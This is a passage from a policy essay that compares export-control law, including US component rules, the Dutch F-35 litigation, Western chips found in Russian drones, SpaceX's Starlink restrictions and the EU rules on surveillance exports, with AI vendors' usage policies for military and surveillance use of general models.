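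Like the see-through rule, Anthropic's usage policy applies even when the component is a small part of the product. It covers the end users of any product that includes Claude. But the see-through rule applies to parts on a list of military items, and a general model does not become a listed item merely because an army uses it. The rule might apply if an integrator trained a model specifically to rank targets and that model qualified as a defence article. A civilian company that later put the same model into software for planning disaster relief would then be selling a product that contains a controlled part.

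Because the rule has no threshold, companies can't easily evade it by adjusting prices. The lack of a threshold also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to design products without American parts, much as an integrator that finds Llama's licence inconvenient can switch to DeepSeek.

### Technology that leaves no part behind

The foreign direct product rules can apply to an item with no American parts. BIS has written several versions for different products, countries and buyers. In general, a foreign item going to a covered destination or buyer is subject to American regulations if it was made directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. An advanced AI chip from a foreign factory can be covered because a machine used to produce it was made with American technology.

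Many versions apply only if the finished item is on a control list. BIS drops that condition for some blacklisted companies, including buyers that supply the Russian military, so even ordinary products can be covered.

A company further down the chain often cannot tell whether the rule applies, because the American contribution may not be visible in the product. BIS offers a model certificate in which a supplier declares that an item would be subject to the regulations if it went to certain places or buyers. Suppliers can pass the certificate along the chain, and a company with ten affiliates in a production chain can have them all sign the same one. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS warns that it does not replace a company's other checks. But it addresses a problem that usage policies mostly ignore, which is that an integrator's customers cannot follow a restriction they don't know about.

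A rule like this could cover step (a), because the coding assistant made the code that joins the databases, even though the assistant is not in the finished system. The present rules would probably not apply, because they cover products of listed technology and software, and an ordinary coding assistant is not listed. Extending them to everything that programmers write with such an assistant would cover a vast amount of harmless software. The trade associations that asked Judge Lin about "Anthropic-assisted work product" were worried about a similar problem.

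The existing rules are workable because they also depend on the destination or buyer. A vendor could similarly forbid the use of its assistant's code in targeting systems for named armies and require integrators to pass the restriction on, but it would still have trouble proving which code came from its assistant.

### The specially designed test

Export lists name many parts individually, but they also contain catch-all entries for unnamed parts that are "specially designed" for a controlled product, such as a military aircraft. Without a limit, an entry like that could cover every screw in the aircraft. The current American test dates from 2013 and has two steps, which officials call catch and release. The Commerce Department's version, published by BIS, is nearly the same as the State Department's, in eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*. (European surveillance controls use the same phrase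 with a different meaning.)

A product is caught if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the list controls. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, whose coded signal could conceivably set off explosives. The opener is not specially designed for that purpose, because its range is short and its coding is less advanced than a detonator usually needs.

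The test also catches any part or software "for use in or with" a controlled product, which is far broader. The second step then releases many of these parts, including a part or program that meets any one of these conditions:

- It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar minor part.
- It does the same job, equally well, as a part in an uncontrolled product that has reached production, and has the same or equivalent form and fit.
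- Its developer knew that it would go into both controlled and uncontrolled products.
- Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
- The government has formally classified it under an entry that does not depend on special design.

A company that relies on what its developers knew or intended to argue that a part should not be controlled needs documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans, design papers or contracts. Without them, the part stays controlled. This requirement is sensible because almost any company under investigation could claim afterwards that it had civilian customers in mind.

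BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain when a modified part still counts as equivalent. A fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft already in production can be released if an engineer reshapes it only to fit a military aircraft. If the engineer also changes something else, such as the fuel flow, the pump is no longer equivalent. This release does not depend on the part's original purpose, so a part first developed for a weapon can escape control once the same part is in ordinary products.

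A general model at step (b) would probably be caught and then released. If the targeting system is a controlled military item, the summariser would be caught as software for use in it. But the vendor's marketing plans and contracts would show a product made for offices, schools and programmers, not for any particular weapon. A vendor that hoped from the start to sell to the Pentagon could still rely on the release for products developed for both civilian and military use.

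Claude Gov is a harder case because Anthropic made it for national security customers. However, the general-purpose release depends on whether the developer had a particular product in mind, such as a type of aircraft, not a particular customer. A model for analysts across the whole government might still count as general-purpose.

An integrator's changes to a model can be roughly judged by comparing them to changes to the fuel pump. Connecting an unchanged model to Maven's databases is like reshaping the pump to fit. Training the model further to rank targets better is more like changing the fuel flow, because it changes the model's performance. The integrator would then struggle to use the release for equivalent parts, and its contracts would probably show that it had a military product in mind.

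But an unmodified general model could rank targets at (d), and it would probably still be released. The test depends mostly on how a part came to exist, not on how much it contributes to the weapon. Anthropic's weapons clause would cover (d) whether or not anyone had retrained the model, so on this point the usage policy is stricter than the export test.

### F-35 parts in the Netherlands

Dutch law treats F-35 parts as military goods that need an export licence, so the parties argued about where the parts were going and who could stop the exports, rather than whether the parts were controlled.

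The Netherlands hosts one of three international hubs that store American-supplied parts for countries that fly the F-35, according to the Dutch law journal NJB. In 2016, the Dutch government granted a permanent licence that allowed deliveries to several countries, including Israel, according to *Supreme Court* (2025), an English summary by the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) of its ruling.

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel responded in Gaza, the trade minister reassessed the licence and left it in place. The government later explained in a letter, copied on berthub.eu, that it had considered under a clause of the licence whether there were broad foreign policy and security reasons to block deliveries to Israel. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum went to court to stop the exports. A judge rejected their claims in summary proceedings, and they appealed.

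On 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the state to stop exporting or transiting F-35 parts with Israel as their final destination. It found a clear risk that Israel would use the jets to commit serious violations of international humanitarian law in Gaza, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, a law firm that presents the claimants' side. The minister then excluded Israel from the licence, but the state appealed. The government later told the Dutch lower house in a letter that it had appealed because foreign policy was for the state to decide, and that this was separate from any judgment about Gaza (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

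After Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, the Dutch lower house passed a motion asking the government to reconsider its F-35 licences and see whether transit could resume as soon as possible, within the limits of the court's ruling. The government's reply is in Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2024).

On 3 October 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, because courts must show restraint on security and foreign policy. But it also ruled that the minister had used the wrong test, and gave him six weeks to reassess the licence by considering whether there was a clear risk of serious violations. If he found one, he could no longer allow exports under the licence.

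The government answered on 14 November, the last day of the six weeks. In Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), ministers wrote that a ceasefire had begun on 10 October and that one month was too short to judge whether it would last. They kept Israel excluded and promised another reassessment within six months. A copy of the parliamentary answers on berthub.eu shows that members of parliament asked to see the assessment under each of the European criteria, not only its outcome.

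The Supreme Court's ruling gives ministers a bad incentive to leave old licences alone. The court held that a minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but has no duty to do so. Reassessment requires the strict test, which a minister may be able to avoid by never reviewing the licence. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, a peer-reviewed article on the judgment, connects the case to the validity of open-ended licences in multinational defence projects. These licences are convenient because nobody has to approve each delivery, but the original approval can become badly out of date. American export guidance handles new information better because it requires sellers to investigate red flags.

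### Tracing, replaceability and harm to allies

The F-35 programme uses what the Dutch government calls a "global spare part pool", according to a November 2026 letter reproduced in 1848.nl's *Schriftelijke reactie op het nieuwsbericht ‘Problemen voor de F-35’* (2026). A ban on exports to one country is easy to apply when a Dutch warehouse sends a crate to Israel, but much harder when the crate goes to another country as programme stock and nobody yet knows which air force will use the part.

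The government maintains that such shipments are lawful. In parliamentary answers published by the Tweede Kamer, it wrote that parts may still move for the wider programme, and that the district court in The Hague confirmed this in July 2024. It also considers the transit of parts from Israel to the United States consistent with the ban. The claimants wanted to keep Dutch exports out of Israeli jets, and a ban based on declared destination does that only if the parts stay where they were sent.

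Even finding the parts can be difficult. In the same exchange, members asked why the shipping company Maersk and the city of Rotterdam gave different accounts of F-35 parts on the *Maersk Izmir*. They also asked about a report that an alderman had said Maersk had not declared the parts to customs, and that an inspection had not found them on board. The November 2026 letter responded to a news report that sensitive F-35 parts were in Chinese possession. If that report is right, the programme can lose control of parts even when its members all agree on who must not have them.

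WorldECR (2025) reported that the state's lawyers argued a Dutch ban would be meaningless in practice because the United States would deliver the parts anyway. This argument is stronger here than it would be for most suppliers, since the parts were American and the Netherlands mainly stored and forwarded them. Rerouting them might cause delays but would probably not ground many jets for long.

But the argument does not fit the legal test. The minister must decide whether there is a clear risk that the exported goods will be used in serious violations, and that risk does not fall because another supplier is willing to send the same goods. Some other governments had also restricted sales. WorldECR notes that Spain halted arms sales to Israel in October 2023 and Britain suspended exports of some weapons in 2024 because they could be used to break international law.

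The government considered the F-35 crucial to Dutch and allied security and wanted the Netherlands to stay in the programme long term. A partner that interrupts deliveries may look unreliable to the others. The Supreme Court left little room for this concern in the reassessment. According to the government's letter, the minister may apply only the criteria of the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's common rules on arms exports, and may not weigh broader foreign policy interests.

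The Dutch experience since February 2024 also suggests that a country can avoid harming allies, at least if it runs a hub. The Netherlands excluded Israel, kept supplying other countries and stayed in the programme. This would be harder for a country whose factories send parts into the pool before anyone has chosen the recipient. It would have to either persuade the programme to track its parts separately or stop contributing them, and stopping could affect every air force that flies the jet.

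### One platform with many users

A general model on an integrator's platform is in some ways like a part in the pool. Several armies and civilian agencies may use the same model through one contract, and the vendor may not know which of them sent a particular request. If one army misuses the system, the vendor faces arguments, like those in the Dutch case, that it cannot trace the use, that a competitor would supply a similar model, and that cutting off the integrator would hurt customers who did nothing wrong.

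The last of these arguments is weaker for a hosted model. Unlike a spare part, which can be in only one aircraft, a model can serve thousands of users at once, and blocking one user takes nothing away from the others. In principle, a vendor could require the integrator to give each army a separate account and suspend only an army that breaks the rules. The vendor has to arrange this in advance, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 for all users showed.

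Tracing the use of a hosted model could also be easier than tracing physical parts, because the host can record every request with its account and time. But someone has to be allowed to read the record, and Anthropic had no such access to the Pentagon's prompts. With a downloaded model, the vendor has no record at all. It also lacks the leverage that suppliers of spare parts have, because an air force has to keep replacing worn aircraft parts, while a copied model keeps working.

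The biggest difference is who can bring a case. Oxfam Novib and the other groups could challenge the F-35 exports because the state had issued a licence and had legal duties when it reassessed that licence. Such groups would normally have no standing under a usage policy. And since a general model would probably not count as specially designed, there may be no export licence to challenge.

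## Commercial chips and Starlink terminals in Russian weapons

Most of the foreign electronics in Russian missiles and drones are ordinary commercial parts, which distributors resell so often that the makers lose track of them. F-35 parts, by contrast, are obviously military, and their suppliers can usually name the warehouse that received them. The effort to keep commercial parts from Russia's military is the largest recent test of end-use rules on cheap, general components.

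The problem is older than the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to Reuters' *The chip challenge* (2022), the American chipmaker Marvell investigated after one of its chips, which cost less than two dollars, turned up in a Russian surveillance drone recovered in 2016.

### Parts in the wreckage

In a teardown, investigators take apart a captured or downed weapon and record the markings on its components. Researchers from RUSI, the British defence institute, spent months in Ukraine in 2022 doing teardowns of 27 Russian systems, including cruise missiles and electronic warfare equipment. They found some 450 different kinds of foreign-made microelectronic component, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Many were of the kind found in household goods such as microwaves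 and were not under export control, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022).

The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) has since published larger counts. *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) covers parts from equipment that Ukraine had destroyed or captured, and Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2024) gives the breakdown by country. *Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026) uses a newer collection from Ukrainian military intelligence. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives the figures for two recent drone models.

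| What investigators examined | Foreign components | From US companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 systems (RUSI, 2022) | At least 450 | 317, or 70% |
| Captured and destroyed equipment (KSE, January 2024) | Almost 2,800 | 72% |
| Ukrainian intelligence's collection (KSE, June 2026) | About 5,800 | About 68% |
| One Geran-4 jet drone, downed in August 2026 | At least 98 | 76, or 78% |
| One Geran-5, downed in September 2026 | 115 | 81, or 70% |

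Investigators had more wreckage to examine each time, so the rising totals do not mean that Russia uses more foreign parts. Ukraine's prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), but it is unclear whether the prosecutors counted types or individual pieces.

The 2022 teardown also could not show that the new controls had failed, because Russia might have bought all the parts legally before the controls took effect. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* includes a photograph of a Texas Instruments chip, dated 1988, that was found in one missile.

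Date codes on newer parts are much better evidence. Of the twelve components in the Geran-4 with readable codes, seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, according to Yurchenko (2026) in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*. None of them could have come from a pre-war stockpile. A timing chip with the markings of the American company CTS was made in March 2026, five months before Ukraine shot the drone down.

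A date code does not show the route a chip took, though. A microcontroller attributed to the European company STMicroelectronics had marks showing it was assembled and tested in Malaysia, so it may never have passed through Europe. The company did not explain how the chip reached Russia. Markings can also be counterfeit, and one drone is a small sample.

The chain can also include an integrator. A Chinese manufacturer builds the flight computers in both new drones specifically for Alabuga, the Russian plant that assembles the drones, and Shumlianskyi found Western chips in those computers. A chipmaker whose distributor supplies that manufacturer may see only a sale to an electronics company.

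A more basic limit of teardowns is that a missile Russia could not build for lack of parts leaves no wreckage, so even a perfect record of the debris would show only the parts Russia obtained.

### What Russia still manages to import

Trade data can help with the missing half, although Russia stopped publishing detailed figures in 2022, so economists have to add up what other countries report selling to it. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) tracks "common high priority" goods, 50 product types on a list shared by the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan. The list has six tiers, from integrated circuits in the first to computer-controlled machine tools in the last.

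They found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period, while its arms factories needed more of them. Direct sales from the countries imposing controls almost disappeared. China's share rose from roughly 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

Russia prepared for the controls by increasing its imports of top-tier chips from the Netherlands, which rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. Some of the later fall in imports may therefore have come from factories using up their stocks, though the date codes suggest that Russia also needed new supplies.

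The data undercount evasion, partly because the United Arab Emirates, a known transit point, publishes no figures by product. Shkurenko also notes that public trade data cannot separate Chinese goods from rerouted Western ones, such as chips sold through Hong Kong, so his estimates must depend on other records or on assumptions. He estimates that about 67% of Russia's high-priority imports come from producers outside the countries with controls, 16% come from those countries through intermediaries, and 13% come from factories that Western companies run elsewhere. By his figures, the share from Western companies fell from 39% in 2023 to 29%.

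The decline was uneven. Machine tools are the only tier in which Russia's imports have risen since the controls began, which is worrying because a machine tool can make weapons for years.

### Following goods through resellers

End-use rules depend on what the seller knows, and the shared list makes them easier to apply. A bank clerk or customs officer cannot judge what a buyer will do with a capacitor, but can check its product code against the list and look more closely at a shipment to a new trading company in Dubai.

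The EU tries to control goods beyond their first sale. Since March 2024, Article 12g of its main Russia sanctions regulation has required exporters of certain goods, including the high-priority items, to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. The contracts must include adequate remedies for a breach, and exporters must report any breach they learn of to the authorities.

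This resembles a usage policy, except that the law makes the clause compulsory, so a buyer cannot remove it by threatening to use another European supplier. But the clause binds only the buyer who signs it. If that buyer sells to a second dealer without repeating the ban, the exporter has no contract with the dealer and may never hear of the sale. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says the parts usually pass through "three or four intermediaries".

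Buyers' written assurances can also be false. In one of several cases that Shkurenko describes, an Estonian court convicted Marine Technics Baltia of exporting equipment to Russian military users with false end-user certificates for Turkey. In a Dutch case, a company that had previously sold to Russia suddenly moved all that business to intermediaries in countries known for evasion. This change would have been visible in the company's own sales records, without tracing any parts.

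Governments also blacklist firms that divert goods. Honest sellers can check customers against a blacklist, but a refused customer can return as a new company. American enforcement has also weakened. YAC News reports that the Commerce Department has gone more than a year without adding anyone to its Entity List for supplying Russia. Since January 2025 the department has imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia, totaling $5.6 million. In the same period it fined Applied Materials alone $252 million for exports to China.

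Pressure on banks has had the clearest effect. Russia's monthly imports of one tier of Indian goods, which includes electronic parts and navigation equipment, rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. The US Treasury had reportedly warned India's banking association in July that banks could face sanctions for handling such trade, and Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to that threat. Such a threat can deter a bank even if it doesn't know which drone a chip will end up in. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* reports simulations suggesting that targeted bans on exporters in third countries also reduced Russia's imports of critical technology.

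### Leaky controls that still cost Russia something

The controls have had some effect, because Russia pays more than other buyers do. Korhonen and Simola (2025) found in *From sanctions to price surges* that sanctioned goods became more expensive for Russia, often drastically, even from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Export-controlled Chinese goods rose in price by an average of 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere (Korhonen and Simola, cited in The Moscow Times, 2025). Chinese ball bearings are one of their examples (cited in Fortune, 2025). Russia spent 76% more on them in 2024 than in 2021 and got 13% fewer, so the price of each had about doubled.

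The size of the markup depends on the comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) calculated in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that in 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300% for high-priority goods, or four times what China's other customers paid. But across all of Russia's suppliers, the premium over the world price stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claim, and Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, possibly because it bought better goods or smaller batches. CEPII's *Working Around Sanctions* (2025) attributes the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to larger exporter margins, so much of the extra money is profit for the exporters.

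The evidence on supply is stronger. *Trade sanctions*, a Bank of Finland publication, combines Russian customs records with company accounts and compares sanctioned imports with others before and after the invasion. Imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had banned their export fell by 55%. When goods from other suppliers and routes are included, the fall through 2023 was 27%. Output at Russian firms that had depended on the affected imports dropped by 14%.

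So the controls leak badly but still do some good. I expect they help most with expensive machinery and goods that factories need in bulk. Paying four times the price for a single two-dollar chip adds six dollars to the cost of a drone, and only a real shortage would stop anyone from building it.

### u-blox's ban on weapons

The Swiss company u-blox, which makes satellite positioning chips, banned the use of its products in weapons in 2002, before any AI company had such a ban. The ban includes systems for identifying targets, and in 2022 u-blox extended it to all military drones and robots, whatever their purpose. The company trains its sales staff on the policy and binds its distributors to it by contract. After Russia invaded Ukraine, u-blox stopped all sales to Russia and Belarus, and later to the other members of their customs union.

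The company acknowledges that Russian forces have nonetheless used its modules in both Russian and Iranian drones. A Ukrainian specialist showed CBS News one of its chips inside a captured Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone, and said the drone "doesn't know where to fly" without it.

u-blox offers several possible explanations. Russia may have bought the chips before the sanctions, or smuggled them in. A customer may have sold surplus stock to a broker in a country without sanctions. Somebody may also have removed them from finished products, since e-scooters, cars and construction machines all contain such receivers. No contract with a distributor can prevent that last route, because the person taking a scooter apart has never agreed to anything.

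The company promises to investigate breaches thoroughly and take legal action, but its statement names no distributor or customer it has caught. Another chipmaker, Nexperia, explains that violators are hard to catch because its distributors resell to thousands of parties, some of which resell again. Its policy is to stop supplying any distributor it learns has violated sanctions.

The weakness of u-blox's policy was that it gave the company no control over a chip that had already left the distributor. Its wording is broad enough to include unarmed reconnaissance drones, and it explicitly covers target identification, as Anthropic's weapons clause covers targeting. The policy probably did stop open sales to arms makers, which would have been cheaper and more reliable for Russia than buying from brokers.

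### The Texas lawsuits

Ukrainian victims have tried to hold chipmakers responsible for this loss of control. In December 2025, five Ukrainians filed suits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics over Russian missile and drone attacks that had injured or killed civilians. The companies got the cases moved to federal court, as Curriden (2026) reported in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*.

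The complaint alleges that the companies were negligent because they failed to screen their distributors properly despite "extensive notice" from governments, investigators and the press that Russia was obtaining their products, according to The Texas Lawbook.

Curriden's *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (2026) describes a hearing in May at which Texas Instruments' lawyer replied that finding a chip in a missile proves nothing about how it got there. He added that the weapons contained chips from many manufacturers, which made it harder to link these four companies to particular attacks. Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law rules out claims under state law. The victims' lawyer relied on the export guidance about knowing customers and looking for red flags, and cited "expert testimony and common sense" when Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how a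 court could tell what ordinary care required.

Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. Curriden (2026), in *Judge*, reports that Fitzwater rejected the argument about federal law but found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged causation. They had to show that a company's conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries and that the injuries would not have happened without it. It is unclear whether the plaintiffs have appealed or filed a new complaint.

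That test is very hard to meet for a distant component. Victims would need wreckage from the attack that harmed them, a chip with a known maker, and a record connecting that chip to a careless sale. Even then, the maker could argue that Russia would have used a competitor's chip. The part of the ruling that favours the victims may matter more in the long run. In this judge's view, export law does not automatically protect a company from a negligence claim.

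Seven Ukrainian civilians are suing the American manufacturer Ubiquiti in New York for more than $75 million, alleging that Russian drone operators used its radio antennas in attacks, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ukrainians sue US manufacturer over use of tech by Russian drone ‘hunters’*.

### Starlink and other services

A positioning chip works for anyone who has it, but a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, works only while SpaceX provides a connection, which the company can withdraw.

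SpaceX first used this power on Ukraine, a customer it supported. Ukraine's army had depended on Starlink since 2022, but in February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended the service to be weaponised and had taken steps to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with it.

Russian forces also obtained terminals through intermediaries, and by early 2026 they were mounting them on attack drones. SpaceX responded by restricting terminals that moved at drone-like speeds. Ukraine then began registering the terminals in use on its territory, and SpaceX cut off unregistered ones without first having to find the dealers who had supplied Russia.

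Neither measure required SpaceX to read anyone's messages. Speed is a rough sign that a terminal is on a drone, and a speed limit affects Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones. Registration keeps a terminal off until somebody vouches for it. This inconveniences legitimate users who have not registered, and a Russian unit could still try to get a Ukrainian to register a terminal for it.

A provider that can cut off a service may still fail to notice misuse. Yurchenko reports that Ukrainian intelligence recovered eight prepaid Lithuanian SIM cards from drones that Russia launched in 2025. A drone can use a SIM card to send its location and stream video. The mobile operator could have blocked the cards at any time, but on the network a drone's traffic resembles an ordinary phone's.

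A hosted AI model is like a Starlink terminal if the vendor controls the servers, because the vendor can suspend an account or keep it inactive until the integrator registers the army and project behind it. Suspending an account would achieve less than disconnecting a drone, though, because any code the model had already written would still work.

Like the chip, a downloaded model works for whoever holds it, whatever the licence forbids. Its supply is also harder to restrict, because an army needs to obtain a model only once. Russia needs about a hundred new foreign components for every Geran-4 it builds, so halving the supply of those components hurts production.

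## When general equipment counts as surveillance equipment: the EU rule and the Cisco case

Police and intelligence agencies build surveillance systems partly from ordinary network equipment and software, much as Russia builds drones from ordinary chips. Law in both the European Union and the United States addresses when the supplier becomes responsible. The EU can require a licence to export certain surveillance products. In the United States, members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement who had been persecuted by China sued the network equipment maker Cisco and lost in the Supreme Court in June 2026. In both cases it matters whether the supplier sold a general product or adapted one for surveillance.

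### Article 5 of the EU regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* governs exports of dual-use items, meaning products with both civil and military uses. Exporting anything listed in its first annex requires a licence. The list includes some surveillance products, such as devices that intercept mobile phone traffic and software that breaks into phones. Article 5 is a catch-all for surveillance products not on the list.

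It applies to "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". They must do this by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The uses that concern Article 5 are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. What the exporter has to do depends on how the concern arises:

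- If the national authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for such a use, the exporter needs a licence.
- If the exporter is aware of such a use from its own checks, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
- A member state may also require a licence when the exporter merely has "grounds for suspecting" such a use.

An authority that imposes a licence requirement normally has to inform the other member states, which makes it harder for an exporter to avoid the requirement by going through another member state. Few places outside the EU have a similar rule. Helder, Klaui and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, noted that the EU rule covers items that American controls do not, and that Britain has not adopted it.

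### What the definition covers

In its October 2024 guidance for exporters, *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5*, the Council of the European Union defines a product as "specially designed" if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. The American catch-and-release test for "specially designed" is quite different.

Surveillance is covert when people cannot objectively expect it. A product needs only one of the four capabilities, so software that analyses data someone else collected can qualify. But the product must be for monitoring people, so tools for monitoring objects or sites fall outside the definition.

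The table applies these tests to several products. The entries on phone tracking, data retention and packet inspection draw on an analysis by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routers and switches | Generally no | Their purpose is to run networks, though exporters should watch for misuse |
| Cameras that film public places | No | They do not take data from information or telecommunication systems |
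| Facial recognition software | Sometimes | It can analyse stored video, but its main purpose must be covert surveillance |
| Tools that trick phone networks into revealing users' locations | Potentially | Secret tracking is what they do |
| Systems that keep intercepted data for police or spies | Potentially | Agencies use them to search the data later |
| Deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic | Depends on the design | It is common in cybersecurity but also a component of surveillance systems |

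Ordinary cloud storage, like the Azure service where Unit 8200 reportedly stored Palestinians' phone calls, would probably fail the main-purpose test even though it did the same job as a purpose-built archive. A version the vendor had customised for an intelligence agency would be a harder case.

SIPRI finds it hard to see how facial recognition software that works on footage from visible public cameras could be designed for *covert* surveillance. The guidelines partly answer this, because surveillance can count as covert if someone processes the footage for a purpose that the people in it don't know about. CDT, a digital rights organisation, objects to limiting the rule to covert surveillance, since seeing the camera does not make the violation any smaller. This is a good objection because, although secrecy matters for spyware, a government that wants to discourage protest may prefer people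 to know that it is watching.

AI appears in the guidelines mostly as part of a larger system. Cameras and simple monitoring tools may not qualify as surveillance equipment by themselves, but a system that combines them with AI or big-data software might. The rule would then apply to the system's exporter, which will often be an integrator rather than the company that made the model.

### A general model that summarises intercepted messages

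Suppose the model at step (b) of the sample pipeline summarises intercepted messages instead of field reports, and a European vendor sells a copy to an army outside the EU. The model analyses data from a telecommunication system, and the people who wrote the messages do not know anyone is reading them. It still does not meet the definition, because its developer built it for general use.

The duty to notify applies only to exporters of cyber-surveillance items, so the vendor would have no duty under Article 5 even if it knew the army was using the summaries to find and torture dissidents. The American rule on military-intelligence users is much stricter here because it is not limited to surveillance products.

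An integrator is in a different position. If it trains the model to pick out opposition supporters in intercepted messages, or sells it inside a system made for reading such messages, surveillance is plainly the main purpose of the finished product. That product may need a licence even without Article 5, because the EU's list already includes "communication monitoring software", which Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) describes as software for police to analyse data from targeted interceptions. A product on the list needs a licence whatever the exporter knows about the customer.

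Exporters are also supposed to consider whether their product could become a component of an abusive system. SIPRI infers that Article 5 could therefore apply to a component sold as a civilian product and later built into a surveillance system, but only if the component was specially designed for covert surveillance. This reading could cover some packet inspection tools, but not a general model.

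Even a covered product raises an issue under Article 5 only if its use is harmful enough. Police can lawfully intercept messages to investigate crimes, and an army that reads its enemy's messages is not necessarily breaking humanitarian law. The exporter therefore has to judge each customer, partly by that customer's human rights record.

It is also unclear whether giving remote access to a model counts as an export. The regulation's definition of an export includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU. A vendor that lets a foreign army download a model clearly does this, but an army that uses a hosted model never receives the software. On a broad reading, the vendor has still made the software available for use. On a narrower one, the phrase covers only letting somebody obtain a copy, which fits the regulation's concern with transmitting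 files, including to a cloud. The European wording is more open to the broad reading than the American rules are, but an authority that adopted it would still have to show that the hosted model was a cyber-surveillance item.

The regulation leaves a clearer gap for human help. It controls technical assistance, which includes training and advice, but its Article 8 does so only for listed items and for uses connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. Those uses do not include repression, so a European engineer could help a foreign secret police force configure a general model it already had without a licence under Articles 5 or 8. Licences for technical assistance are also rare. Detailed figures for 2024 in the European Commission's *Komisjoni aruanne Euroopa Parlamendile ja nõukogule* show only one, from Italy, worth €11,000, though France and the Netherlands gave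 no figures.

### How often authorities use it

Nobody outside government can say exactly how often Article 5 has led to a licence requirement. In October 2024, SIPRI called the use of Article 5 "limited to date" and thought one likely reason was that exporters did not understand how to apply it. Businesses had asked for case studies and concrete examples of products that might need a licence, but the final guidelines included no case studies.

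The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024. Authorities granted 293 licences and refused 13. The report's text gives no separate figure for unlisted items, but interception systems accounted for 233 applications, communication monitoring software for 46 and intrusion software for 18, leaving 23 for everything else, including other listed products. If each application concerned one type of item, unlisted items made up at most about 7% of the total. These figures might not include companies that notified their authority and were told they needed no licence.

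Human Rights Watch sent information requests to all 27 member states to fill the gaps. It found sales of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda, but most of the gaps remained. The Commission's reporting rules separate the type of product from its destination, so readers usually cannot tell what went where. The Commission says this protects exporters' confidentiality, because so few companies sell these products that the details might identify them.

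The organisation mainly criticises Article 5 for depending on companies to report their own sales, which is against their interest. This seems right, and the wording makes the problem worse. An exporter must act when it is aware of a bad use "according to its due diligence findings", so a company that looks less carefully will find less to report. The guidelines don't allow a company to stay passive, but they aren't binding. Germany's export authority warns in a leaflet that "passivity does not protect" and that deliberately looking away may count as awareness.

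In June 2026 the European Commission began an overall evaluation of the regulation, with a public consultation to follow in July, according to its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). PwC's *EU Commission* adds that the Commission will interview some of the affected companies.

### Falun Gong's case against Cisco

The lawsuit against Cisco began in 2011 and concerned the Golden Shield, China's system for censoring and monitoring the internet. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had developed customised software in California for the Golden Shield and sold it to the Chinese authorities, who used it to identify, arrest and torture Falun Gong practitioners (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco in court, describes these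 as lawful sales of networking hardware and software.

The plaintiffs relied on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute, from 1789, lets foreigners bring certain claims for violations of international law in American courts. The Torture Victim Protection Act allows suits against individuals for torture under the authority of a foreign state, and one plaintiff used it against two Cisco executives. The plaintiffs accused Cisco's staff of aiding and abetting torture, not of committing it themselves.

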